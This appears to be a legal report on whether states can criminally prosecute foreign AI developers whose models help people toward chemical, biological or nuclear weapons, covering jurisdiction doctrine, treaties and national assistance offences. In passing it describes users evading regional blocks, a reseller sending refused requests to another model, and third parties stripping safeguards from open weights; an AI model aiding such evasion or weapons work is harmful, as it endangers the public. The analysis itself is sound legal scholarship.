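# Extraterritorial criminal liability for AI help with weapons of mass destruction

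## What is weapons uplift, and why does the developer's location matter?

Extraterritorial criminal liability for weapons uplift means that one state could punish a company or person in another state because an AI model they built or offered helped someone work towards a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Lawyers usually call all three weapons of mass destruction, though statutes define the phrase differently. The subject combines two older questions in criminal law: how far a person is responsible for a crime they helped someone else commit, and how far a state may punish acts done outside its borders. As of early December 2026, no prosecution of a foreign developer for weapons uplift was publicly known. Lawyers must therefore mostly argue from statutes written for other purposes and cases about other harms.

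### Uplift

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with what that person could do without it. A model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who already owns and understands it, but the same answer may be a good deal of help to someone who would never have found the right page. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the US company that makes the Claude models, uses the word slightly differently, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it. The difference matters in criminal law because a person can become better able to build a weapon without yet having hurt anyone.

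Experts distinguish two ways AI can provide weapons uplift. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than fifty specialists in Washington in June 2025. Several thought that general-purpose language models lower the barrier for people with little training. Others worried more about specialised biological design tools, which may expand what a skilled team can attempt.

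Measuring either effect is hard. A model's answer can look competent and still fail in the laboratory, where results depend on equipment, materials and skills that people rarely write down. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models built in 2022. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model, are therefore unlikely to give a court a precise figure.

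Real cases are even less clear. Anthropic described five in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the company's weakest models over several weeks, and the company judged the uplift to be little more than clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. These assessments deserve some caution because the company was evaluating its own product. It did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, since the same work might lead to a vaccine or a drug. A prosecutor would often have to start from similarly ambiguous facts.

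### Weights, services and the companies behind them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, describes models with potentially trillions of parameters, variables whose weights the training process adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it.

The developer is the company or person that trains the model and decides on its release. It can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet through a hosted service, which runs on its own computers or a contractor's. The service's provider can refuse requests, record who asked for what, and close accounts. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. It then no longer controls the downloaded copies.

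A developer can ban users from a hosted service, but they may find a way back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold access to Claude in regions where the company does not offer it, and the operator was back within days. When users run a model locally, the developer has no account to ban. According to the same report, a consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the finished system ran on other models installed on the customer's own premises. Closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the system.

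The deployer is whoever offers a model to users, whether or not it trained the model. One company is often both developer and deployer. With the chatbot Grok, the two are separate companies, at least on paper. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* explains that xAI built Grok and the social network X makes it available. The operator of the unauthorised platform that resold Claude was also, in practice, a deployer, though it acted against the developer's wishes. The platform served dozens of life scientists and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

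This division of labour also matters for blame. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* notes that the AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows what the project is for, and the laboratory controls the experiment. None of them sees the whole, which will make criminal liability harder to assign because courts normally require the act and the guilty mind in the same defendant.

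### Three powers of a state

If the developer, the user and the victims are all in one country, the state faces many difficult questions about guilt but few about its own authority. It can send police to the company's office. When the developer is abroad, the state's authority has to be considered as three separate powers, some of which extend further than others.

A state has the power to make law for an act, to try someone for it, and to enforce the result. Extraterritorial jurisdiction, a state's power to apply its law to acts done outside its territory, mostly concerns the making of law. A parliament can, without any other country's help, make it an offence for anyone, anywhere, to help with a nerve-agent attack on its people. The state's courts may then be willing to hear a case, but its police may not arrest the accused or search an office in another country without that country's consent.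 A state can therefore have a valid offence in its law and no way to obtain the defendant or the evidence.

A French investigation unrelated to weapons illustrates all three powers. Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into X in January 2025 and later widened it to Grok. According to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026), the suspected offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of minors and denial of crimes against humanity. France had outlawed these acts and could enforce that law at home, where police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for questioning on 20 April, but neither came.

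In May, the Paris prosecutor handed the inquiry to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If they failed to appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation, but it would not oblige American police to act. Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes* adds that the US Department of Justice had reportedly declined to cooperate. In late August, the head of the Paris cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). The French authorities could open and continue the case on their own, but they could not make the people they most wanted to question appear.

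A developer's location affects how easily a prosecutor can get its internal records. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* reports that his office subpoenaed more than two years of the company's internal policies and training materials on user threats. Those records might show what the developer knew about a danger. A foreign state would probably have to ask the developer's home government for them.

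### Double criminality

Double criminality is the requirement that an act be a crime under the law of both states concerned. It serves two separate purposes. For example, a man from a country that bans cannabis might smoke it on holiday in a country that allows it.

Suppose a developer returns home, and a prosecutor there wants to charge him for what he did abroad. Many states allow this only if the act was also a crime where it took place. If it was legal there, he can't be charged unless the legislature has dropped that requirement.

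Now suppose he stays where he is and his home country requests his extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect from one state to another. The holiday country will normally extradite him only if its own law punishes the same conduct. Because it does not, the request would normally fail. Here the holiday country sets the requirement, so his home legislature cannot repeal it. States can agree to relax it, as members of the European Union have done with one another for 32 listed categories of serious offence.

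The requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries applies to what the accused did, which for a developer is training and releasing a model. Practically every legal system punishes a poison attack on a crowd, but it is far less clear that both countries would treat the developer's conduct as a crime. The answer may differ between a developer that knew of a particular plot and one that was merely careless.

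### The nearest real cases

No prosecution of a foreign developer for AI help with weapons of mass destruction is publicly known, though there may be sealed charges or early investigations. None of the cases that have surfaced involves both a foreign developer and a weapon of this kind. The Paris inquiry crosses a border but concerns images, speech and data. The Florida investigation concerns violence that a chatbot allegedly assisted, but the company is American and the weapon was a gun.

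Law professors consulted for NDTV's *Can ChatGPT Be Charged In A Murder* (2026) considered criminal liability in the Florida case realistic but deeply complicated. By late September, the state was also pressing a civil case it had filed on 1 June, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). No criminal charges against OpenAI had come to light by then. On 3 December, a coalition of other American state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

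Civil claims, which seek money or a court order, have gone further than criminal ones, and at least one crosses a border. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists a claim by the Canadian province of British Columbia, which alleges that OpenAI failed to alert police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The Initiative also asks which country's courts would decide the case if a biological incident began in one state and spread to several others, a question nobody has had to answer yet.

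### Cases A, B and C

There is no real case to work from, so this report uses three invented ones. In each, F is the foreign state where the developer is based and P is the state that wants to prosecute. The company does not want an attack in any of them, because nearly all the doubts about guilt concern companies that release a product and hope it does no harm, rather than companies that set out to arm a poisoner. The cases leave open what the company knew or suspected.

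**Case A.** A company in F runs a hosted service. A user in P gets help from it with a weapon, then attacks people in P. Police in P can arrest the user and charge him under ordinary domestic law, so the only hard question is what P can do about the company, whose staff and records are in F. This can happen even if the company never sought customers in P. The users in Anthropic's biology cases got around regional blocks meant to keep them out.

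**Case B.** A company in F publishes a model's weights. A third party strips out the safeguards, another company hosts the altered model, and a user in P relies on it for help with a weapon. The original developer never dealt with the user, has no account to close, and may not know that the altered version exists. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar but less serious hypothetical in civil law, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gives patients bad advice. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's remains "legally unsettled". Criminal liability requires more than civil liability, so the developer in Case B is in a stronger legal position than the American company in Tran's example.

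**Case C.** A national of P works at the company in F and approved the release of the model. Prosecutors pursue individuals as well as companies. Paris prosecutors, for example, summoned Musk and Yaccarino as the managers of X at the time of the events. The employee has a further connection to P, the prosecuting state, because she is its citizen, and many states claim the power to punish their nationals for what they do abroad. P may also have leverage over her that it lacks over the company, since she may own property there or come back to visit.

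## When does international law let a state punish acts done abroad?

The employee in Case C is a citizen of P, which gives her a tie to P that her company lacks. International lawyers call such a tie a ground of jurisdiction, and they usually recognise five. A state may punish a crime because it happened on the state's territory, the offender is a national, the victim is a national, the act threatened the state's vital interests, or every state may punish that crime. Under the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential American summary of the rules, a state needs a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, except where a crime is of concern to all states. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle 2024) presents this as the conventional view before arguing against it.

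The grounds limit a state's power to make law. If P creates an offence without one, it wrongs F. P's own judges may still apply the offence, and in many countries they must if the statute is clear. But F can protest, and it has a legitimate reason to refuse P any help.

### The *Lotus* judgment

On 2 August 1926, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*. The *Boz-Kourt* sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision, and the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France insisted that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court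 of Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the prosecution. Turkey answered that it needed no such rule, so long as none forbade it. In September 1927 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, so Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest Demons. But it refused to extend that rule to laws about foreign events, or to trials on a state's own territory. It found that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in those matters, which only a specific prohibition can narrow.

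Few lawyers would now rely on the broadest reading of that passage, which would nearly settle P's case because P would need only to show that no rule forbids it to punish foreign AI developers. Judge Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, rejected the notion that "every door is open unless it is closed" by treaty or custom. He thought a state's criminal law could apply to what a foreigner did in foreign territory only under an exception that states generally accepted. Later opinion has moved towards his view. Amoroso (2022), in *Criminal repression of CBRN-related violations which do not amount to international crimes*, treats it as agreed that a state now needs a rule permitting it to apply its law beyond its own territory and its own nationals. Criddle can scarcely imagine a more sweeping invitation to legal imperialism than the 1927 wording.

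The narrower part of the judgment has held up better and is more useful to P. The eight victims died on a Turkish ship, and the Court treated a ship as equivalent to the territory of its flag state. It observed that courts in many countries treat an offence as committed in their own territory if one of its elements, and especially its effects, occurred there, even when the offender was abroad. Turkey could therefore win on territory alone. P can do the same if the facts allow, without having to argue that international law permits whatever it does not forbid.

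### Territory

In the textbook example, someone in one state shoots across the border and injures a person in another. The second state has jurisdiction, as Colangelo (2011) explains in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law*. Some lawyers treat this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction and others as a separate "effects" ground. The Restatement's test for effects requires the conduct abroad to have a substantial effect inside the state. A successful chemical attack would easily meet that test.

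A developer is further removed from the harm than a gunman, and may not have intended to harm anyone in P or even thought about P. *Lotus* partly addresses this point, because nobody accused Demons of meaning to sink the collier. One argument before the Court was that manslaughter cannot be located where the victims die if the accused had no intention directed at that place. The Court doubted this, because the law punishes manslaughter more for its effects than for the offender's intention, which makes the place of the effects very important. The Court left the final word to Turkish law, but it found no international rule against locating the offence where the victims died. A merely careless company therefore cannot defeat P's territorial claim just by proving that it meant no harm.

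*Lotus* did not decide whether the claim still holds when another person's deliberate crime comes between the accused's conduct and the harm. Demons's alleged negligence led directly to the deaths. In Case A, a user decided to attack people, and the company's part was answering his questions. Most states would probably still accept P's claim if P's law treats helping as a share in the main crime, because the main crime took place entirely in P. If P's law instead makes helping a separate offence, complete once the help is given, P has to show where the company gave it, and courts have been inconsistent about where online acts take place.

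The same ground is harder to rely on in Case B. The deaths occurred in P, but the developer published the file in F, and three other parties made their own choices before anyone died. No agreed rule sets how many independent decisions may come between an act and its effect, but after three, the developer's link with P is hard to call a "genuine connection". P has a much stronger territorial claim against the host that served the user.

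Jurisdiction is harder still to justify when an attack fails. Colangelo describes effects jurisdiction as covering acts abroad that have, or are intended to have, effects in the state. If police in P arrest the user before he hurts anyone, there are no casualties, and the company intended none. P could argue that the user's possession of a dangerous agent is an effect or an element of the offence. That is a fair argument where possession is itself a crime, but it is weaker than one based on deaths. Some versions of the effects test also require both intent and actual effects. Criddle recounts how an American appeals court, in a 1945 antitrust case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, applied American law to conduct overseas that was intended to affect American markets and did affect them. If P's courts required both, a company that had tried to block users in P would have a decent defence.

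P's territorial claim does not displace F's. The Court in *Lotus* thought it natural that France and Turkey should each be able to exercise jurisdiction over the whole incident. F could prosecute the company for what it did in F. If F chose not to, P's claim would be no weaker.

### Nationality

P's case against the employee in Case C is the easiest to justify. Even Loder accepted that a state's criminal law may apply to its nationals abroad. Criddle, who would cut back most of the other grounds, agrees, provided the state gives its citizens overseas full political rights. Japan's Penal Code applies more than a dozen offences, including homicide and kidnapping, to Japanese nationals anywhere. P could apply its law to the employee's decision to approve the release even if the attack happened somewhere else.

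Nationality does not give P jurisdiction over her employer. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, which here is F, and employing a citizen of P does not change that. The result can look arbitrary. If six people approved the release and only one is a citizen of P, nationality gives P jurisdiction over her alone, although her colleagues may have had more influence over the decision.

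Colangelo argues that a state may not apply its law to conduct over which it had no authority when the conduct took place. On that view, P could not rely on nationality if the employee became its citizen only after the model came out.

### Victims and vital interests

Victim nationality adds little in Cases A and B, where people die on P's own soil. It would matter if the user released an agent at an airport in a third country and killed tourists from P. France argued in *Lotus* that a victim's nationality alone could never justify trying a foreigner for an offence abroad, and the Court expressly reserved its opinion. This ground has since gained acceptance. The Restatement now includes it, and Colangelo accepts it in some circumstances. Austria, Belgium and Germany are among the states that list it in the United Nations' *Summary table of national provisions* (2023), which deals with crimes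 by UN personnel.

Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality gives a developer little notice of which states could prosecute it. A developer can find out which countries its customers are in, but it cannot know whose citizens will be in a crowd that a stranger attacks two years later, so its exposure would extend to nearly every state with such a law. A similar dispute over published information arose in the 1880s, when the United States protested Mexico's trial of an American under Mexican law for libelling a Mexican in a newspaper in the United States. A developer that lawfully publishes model weights in F could object to prosecution in P on much the same grounds, though its case would differ in that publishing weights, unlike libel, is not directed at the victim.

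That difference also limits the protective ground, which covers acts abroad against a state's security or other fundamental interests. Spying and counterfeiting the currency are the usual examples. P could plainly use this ground against someone who planned a nerve agent attack on its parliament from abroad. But the Restatement requires conduct "directed against" the state. A company that releases a general-purpose model has not directed anything at P, so the ground probably fails in all three cases unless the company knew of the plot and helped anyway.

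The protective ground would lose the one element that limits it if making such a capability available to everyone counted as a sufficient threat, as P might argue. Criddle points to Russia's criminal code, which applies to foreigners abroad whose crimes run against Russian interests. Russian prosecutors have announced indictments against the prosecutor and a judge of the International Criminal Court for their work at the court. Criddle doubts that the protective principle covers this, but the indictments give other governments reason to distrust loose definitions of a vital interest.

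### Universal jurisdiction

Under universal jurisdiction, any state may prosecute certain crimes, even if it has no link to them. The Restatement's examples, quoted by Criddle, include piracy, slave trading, torture, genocide, war crimes and some terrorist acts. The prosecuting state must use international law's definition of the crime. According to Colangelo, this is because it is enforcing a rule that belongs to all states, whereas a state acting on one of the other grounds can largely decide for itself what to forbid. P therefore could not create its own offence of reckless model release and claim universal jurisdiction over it.

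Using chemical weapons in an armed conflict is a war crime. Denmark once relied on universal jurisdiction to charge Nizar al-Khazraji, an Iraqi general allegedly involved in chemical attacks on Iranian troops and Kurds, but he escaped from house arrest in 2003 and the trial never finished. A poisoning in peacetime, as in Case A, is not a war crime. P would have to treat it as terrorism, where the law is less settled. Amoroso notes that the Special Tribunal for Lebanon found that customary law, the unwritten law that grows from what states do and accept as binding, requires states to prosecute suspected terrorists on their own territory. The International Court of Justice and the UN's International Law Commission have avoided taking a position on any general duty of that kind.

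### What the weapons treaties require and allow

When general international law leaves it unclear whether a state may punish acts done abroad, a treaty can permit it among the treaty's parties. The main weapons instruments differ a good deal in how much they require states to punish such acts.

| Instrument | What states must cover | What states may add |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Acts on their territory or elsewhere under their jurisdiction or control | No further ground listed |
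| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII(1) | Acts on their territory, and acts of their nationals anywhere | Universal jurisdiction, in the view of the treaty's own organisation |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention, Article 9 | Acts on their territory, ships and aircraft; acts of their nationals; suspects they find on their territory and do not extradite | Acts against their nationals or their government premises abroad; acts meant to coerce them; acts of stateless residents; acts on government-operated aircraft |
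| Security Council Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | Weapons activity by non-state actors, and assistance with it | No ground listed for acts abroad |

The treaty text is least detailed for biological weapons, where much of the worry about uplift lies. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit" their development and acquisition. Amoroso reports that scholars read this as a duty to pass criminal law, although the article does not mention crime or specify a mental element. It also does not expressly require parties to cover their nationals abroad. In Case C, the convention therefore does not clearly oblige P to have a law that applies to its citizen in F, though general international law allows P to pass one.

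The Chemical Weapons Convention does create that duty. Under Article VII(1)(c), each party must extend its penal law to forbidden activities "undertaken anywhere" by natural persons (human beings) who hold its nationality. The clause therefore covers the employee but does not oblige P to pursue companies abroad. Compliance has been incomplete. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, told the United Nations in a letter that 136 parties, or 72 per cent, had reported making the forbidden activities criminal, and 121 had reported that their law extended to nationals abroad (OPCW, 2014).

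According to the same letter, the convention neither requires nor forbids universal jurisdiction, and only a limited number of parties had adopted it. The letter lists Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland. The OPCW had found no case in which a state used universal jurisdiction under these laws to prosecute the use of chemical weapons.

Amoroso interprets such treaties differently. Where a treaty requires states to criminalise an act but does not mention wider jurisdiction, he would limit jurisdiction to territory and nationality. This disagreement repeats the *Lotus* argument on a smaller scale. If states are free to act unless a rule prohibits it, Sweden needs no permission from the convention. If they need permission, Sweden has to find it elsewhere, perhaps in the customary ban on using chemical weapons. That ban might support jurisdiction over a person who used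 such a weapon, but it would be a much weaker basis for jurisdiction over a company whose model explained something to that person.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 has the most elaborate rules. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014), which gives the text, separates what parties "shall" do from what they "may" do. The convention also has a rule for suspects who travel. Suppose F, P and a third state, T, are all parties, and an executive of the company in F flies to T, which is unconnected with the attack. If she is alleged to have committed an offence under the convention, T must either extradite her or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The prosecutors may still decide that the evidence does not justify a trial, as in any other grave case.

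All this applies only if she committed one of the convention's offences. Those include acting as an accomplice, and intentionally contributing to a group's crime either to further its criminal purpose or knowing what the group intends. An executive who approved a general release and hoped nobody would misuse it is hard to fit into either category. Article 7 has the wording closest to AI help. It requires parties to act against people on their territory who "knowingly provide technical assistance or information" for these offences. This obliges F to deal with its own residents but does not give P authority over them.

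The *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* has 120 parties, by the United Nations' count. For chemical and biological attacks, the nearest equivalent is the Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997, whose definition of a lethal device includes toxic chemicals and biological agents. Amoroso lists it among the treaties that cover accomplices and contain an extradite-or-prosecute rule. But the 1997 convention applies to attacks and attempts, so it may not cover someone who has only begun to culture an organism.

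The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* needed no ratification, so it also binds states that never joined these treaties. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) describes it as legally binding on every UN member. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors who make, acquire or use these weapons, and against attempts to "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them". Both F and P must therefore have an offence of assisting. A private company can be a non-state actor in this sense. But the paragraph does not define assistance or set a mental element, and it does not require P to apply its offence to people in F. P can cite the paragraph as evidence that F has accepted the underlying rule, but P still needs one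 of the five grounds for jurisdiction.

### Colangelo's argument about nuclear smuggling

Lawyers asked whether treaties and resolutions of this kind could together support wider jurisdiction over smugglers well before anyone asked the same about AI. At a 2011 workshop in Washington, they discussed whether any state could try people who traffic in dual-use nuclear goods, which have both peaceful and military uses. Colangelo argued that universal jurisdiction over this trade was a sensible goal and that international law had a way to reach it, but he did not think states had it yet.

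Colangelo starts from the principle that nobody should be punished under a law that did not apply to them when they acted. Lawyers usually apply this principle to time, as when a state bans something and then prosecutes people who did it before the ban. Colangelo also applies it to place and calls this geographic legality. If P arrests a visiting executive from F, custody lets P's courts try her, but it cannot make P's law apply backwards to what she did in F if P had no ground for applying it on the day of the release.

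A universal crime avoids the problem, because international law already bound her in F. To decide whether a crime is universal, Colangelo looks for an international prohibition, liability for individuals as well as states, and jurisdiction for every state. Treaties can help to produce all three. The Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft obliges parties to extradite or prosecute any suspect they find, even when the crime took place in a country outside the treaty. He argues that so many states joined and applied the convention that its ban became customary law and now binds everyone. National laws can have the same effect if enough states pass and use them, but until the new custom exists, each such prosecution risks being a breach of international law. He therefore considers a treaty safer. He insists that an act's danger alone does not make it a universal crime. Smuggling,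 for example, might lead to as many deaths as genocide, but the law on genocide still would not cover it.

The argument applies fairly well to deliberate accomplices who use AI. Someone who knowingly used a model to help a group plan a nuclear attack would fall under a single treaty that contains a prohibition, individual liability and an extradite-or-prosecute rule. By Colangelo's reasoning, those rules may eventually bind states outside the treaty too. The argument fails early for an ordinary developer, because no treaty in this group prohibits releasing a model on the ground that it might make a stranger more capable. The closest thing to a worldwide prohibition is the word "assist" in Resolution 1540, but the resolution gives no state jurisdiction over assistance abroad. In 2011, Colangelo found state practice on smuggling too patchy to support firm conclusions, and there is no known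 state practice on foreign AI developers.

His own safeguard supports the same conclusion. Because dual-use goods are mostly harmless, he would require proof of criminal intent. Otherwise the law could punish a whole chain of suppliers because the final buyer turned out to want a bomb. Case B involves such a chain, and the company at its start did not want an attack.

Colangelo also defends the goal by comparison with piracy. Privateers did much the same things as pirates, but with a government's permission. Any state could punish pirates because they endangered everyone and no state took responsibility for them. An AI company with a registered office and a regulator is different because F can inspect it, fine it or shut it down. The comparison therefore fits the original developer of a model poorly, unless F refuses to regulate at all. It does fit an anonymous group that strips the model's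 safeguards and reposts it from an unknown location.

### The objection from sovereignty

Criddle argues that peoples have a right to self-determination, which includes choosing the laws they live under, and that a foreign state infringes this right by imposing laws they have not accepted. He therefore considers jurisdiction based on effects, the victim's nationality or the protective principle suspect. He finds it easier to justify jurisdiction based on the offender's nationality, and laws that enforce a norm the other people has already adopted by treaty or custom. He acknowledges that this is a minority position, since few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to legislate beyond their borders.

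His description of the practice is more convincing than his legal conclusion. Many states claim wide jurisdiction, but powerful states are better able to back their claims with credible threats, and weaker ones generally refrain from enforcing theirs. He expects the same with AI, and cites the European Union's AI Act, which applies to providers in other countries when people in the Union use their systems' output. *Lotus* fits his argument poorly, though. He regards the judgment as a licence for empire, but it upheld Turkey's right to try a Frenchman just after Turkey had freed itself from the capitulations, old arrangements that exempted Europeans from its courts.

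His test distinguishes two prosecutions in Case A that might look alike. If P charges the company with knowingly helping a poisoner, it enforces a rule that F has also accepted, through the Chemical Weapons Convention if F is a party and through Resolution 1540 in any event. If P charges it with releasing a model whose safeguards P's parliament considers inadequate, P is setting safety policy for F, whose voters may have chosen differently. But even for the first charge, F's consent through Resolution 1540 is weak. Fifteen governments adopted the resolution, and Chatham House remarked that such resolutions make law much faster than treaties do. F agreed to the Security Council's general powers when it joined the United Nations, which is less than agreeing to a particular crime.

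P can answer that its people never voted for F's lenient rules and are the ones who were poisoned. Criddle replies that states have other strong means of dealing with threats from abroad and seldom need to legislate alone. This reply is more persuasive for market regulation than for a mass killing on P's territory, where P can invoke a principle that a divided Court endorsed in 1927 and that most states still accept. The reply is also stronger when none of P's people have died and P relies on the protective principle to police a foreign company's release decisions.

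## Does help from an AI model count as assistance under existing weapons offences?

A ground of jurisdiction lets P apply its criminal law to the company in F, but P also needs an offence that fits what the company did. Legislators wrote most weapons offences with smugglers, chemical traders and state laboratories in mind. A prosecutor has to show that a model's technical answer is the kind of help the offence covers, and that it contributed enough to someone's crime, before turning to the company's state of mind.

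The offence requires an act by the company, because a model cannot be a defendant. P would argue that running the service is the act, and that the company helps a user each time its computers send him an answer, even if no employee reads it, just as a shop makes a sale when a customer uses its vending machine. The company would reply that it did nothing for this user in particular, since it offered everyone the same service. No court is known to have decided between these arguments in a weapons case. The wording of the statutes gives P some support, because most refer broadly to assisting or facilitating someone else's weapons work and don't specify how the help must be given.

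### What the statutes count as help

Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main federal criminal statute, treats helpers differently depending on the weapon. Section 229 covers assisting any person in any way to make, acquire or use a chemical weapon. Section 175, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, is narrower. It covers a helper who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to develop, produce, acquire or possess an agent for use as a weapon. An individual is not an organisation, so these words do not cover a company whose model helped a man working alone.

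In that man's case, prosecutors would need the general accomplice rule in section 2 of the same title, which punishes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a federal crime as if he had committed it himself. Advice is enough, but the user must have committed an offence. That requirement is easier to meet because section 175 also punishes attempts, with a maximum sentence of life. Still, two lone users could have nearly identical conversations with a chatbot, one about a chemical and one about a microbe, and prosecutors would have to charge the company under different provisions.

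Three other American offences apply more directly to advice. Section 842(p) covers teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it by any means, so it requires neither goods nor a finished weapon, though its mental element is demanding. Section 2339A punishes material support for a list of serious crimes, including the chemical and biological offences. Support includes services, training and expert advice, defined as advice drawn from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. A detailed answer from a model could fit that definition, unless a court decides that only a human can be an expert. Section 832 uses the same definition of support, but covers only support for the weapons programmes of US-designated terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism.

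British law comes closest to describing uplift, but only for nuclear weapons. Under section 47(3) of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, a person participates in developing or producing a nuclear weapon if he does any act that facilitates another person's "capability to produce or use a nuclear weapon". Uplift is an increase in that capability, so an offence can be complete once the user has become more capable, long before he has a device. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

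The same Act covers AI advice most directly for nuclear weapons and has no equivalent provision for biological weapons. Its main addition on biological weapons concerns people who transfer an agent or toxin, or arrange for someone else to do so, and a chatbot that gives advice does neither. A prosecutor would have to treat the company as an accomplice to the user's offence. If the user is a foreigner acting abroad, section 50 applies to anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures, or incites" them, and counselling someone means advising them.

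Switzerland and Germany both use the verb *fördern* for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons alike. Article 34(1) of the Swiss *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material* sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who *fördert* the development, making, brokering, acquisition or possession of these weapons. The English translation has "assisting", though "promoting" or "furthering" is closer to the German. Sections 19 and 20 of Germany's law on weapons of war, the *Gesetz über die Kontrolle von Kriegswaffen* (1961), use the same verb. The basic penalty is one to five years in prison for nuclear weapons and at least two years for biological and chemical ones.

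Neither law requires the helper to supply an object or the weapon to be finished. German law counts parts and substances made specially for a nuclear weapon as nuclear weapons, so someone who helps with a specialised component could be helping to make a nuclear weapon in the legal sense. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, has also read "developing" to cover all measures to create the technological basis for nuclear weapons.

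Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995 is closer to export control. It has separate offences for supplying goods and for providing services that will or may assist a weapons programme. A hosted model is a service in the ordinary sense, and the offence applies whether or not the programme succeeds.

| Provision | Help it covers | Main limit on a case about a model |
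|---|---|---|
| US § 175 (biological) | Assisting | The recipient must be a foreign state or an organisation |
| US § 229 (chemical) | Assisting in any way | The help must be towards an act the chemical weapons ban covers |
| US § 832 | Services, training, expert advice | Only programmes of designated terrorist groups or states |
| US § 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information | Demanding mental element |
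| US § 2339A | Services, training, expert advice | The help must be for a crime on the statute's list |
| UK 2001 Act, s. 47(3) | Any act that facilitates capability or manufacture | Nuclear weapons only |
| UK 2001 Act, s. 50 | Aiding, counselling, procuring, inciting | The person helped must be a foreigner acting abroad |
| UK biological transfer offence | Handing over an agent or toxin, or arranging it | Advice alone is not enough |
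| Swiss Art. 34(1)(c) | Promoting development, manufacture or acquisition | Someone else must commit the main offence |
| German §§ 19–20 | Promoting development, manufacture or acquisition | Exception for work meant to protect against the weapons |
| Australian 1995 Act | Services that will or may assist | There must be a weapons programme |

The offences that require goods or an existing weapon mostly concern possession and transfer. A company whose AI model only answers questions does not possess a toxin or transfer a bomb, so it can be guilty of those offences only as the accomplice of someone who does.

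All these laws also allow peaceful work, which matters for the biologists in Anthropic's cases. Section 175 excludes protective purposes and genuine research from what counts as use as a weapon, and Congress added that it did not intend the law to restrict peaceful science. German law exempts acts that are both suited to and intended for protection against the weapons. The same answer about an organism could therefore be lawful help if given to a vaccine researcher and criminal help if given to a poisoner.

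### Suppliers of poison and chemicals

The oldest precedent is a British military trial held in Hamburg in March 1946. *The Zyklon B Case*, the published law report, describes the prosecution of Bruno Tesch and two of his staff. Tesch owned a firm that distributed a prussic acid gas for killing lice and other vermin. Its customers included the SS, which used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The three were charged with a war crime for supplying the gas while knowing it was used to kill Allied nationals in concentration camps.

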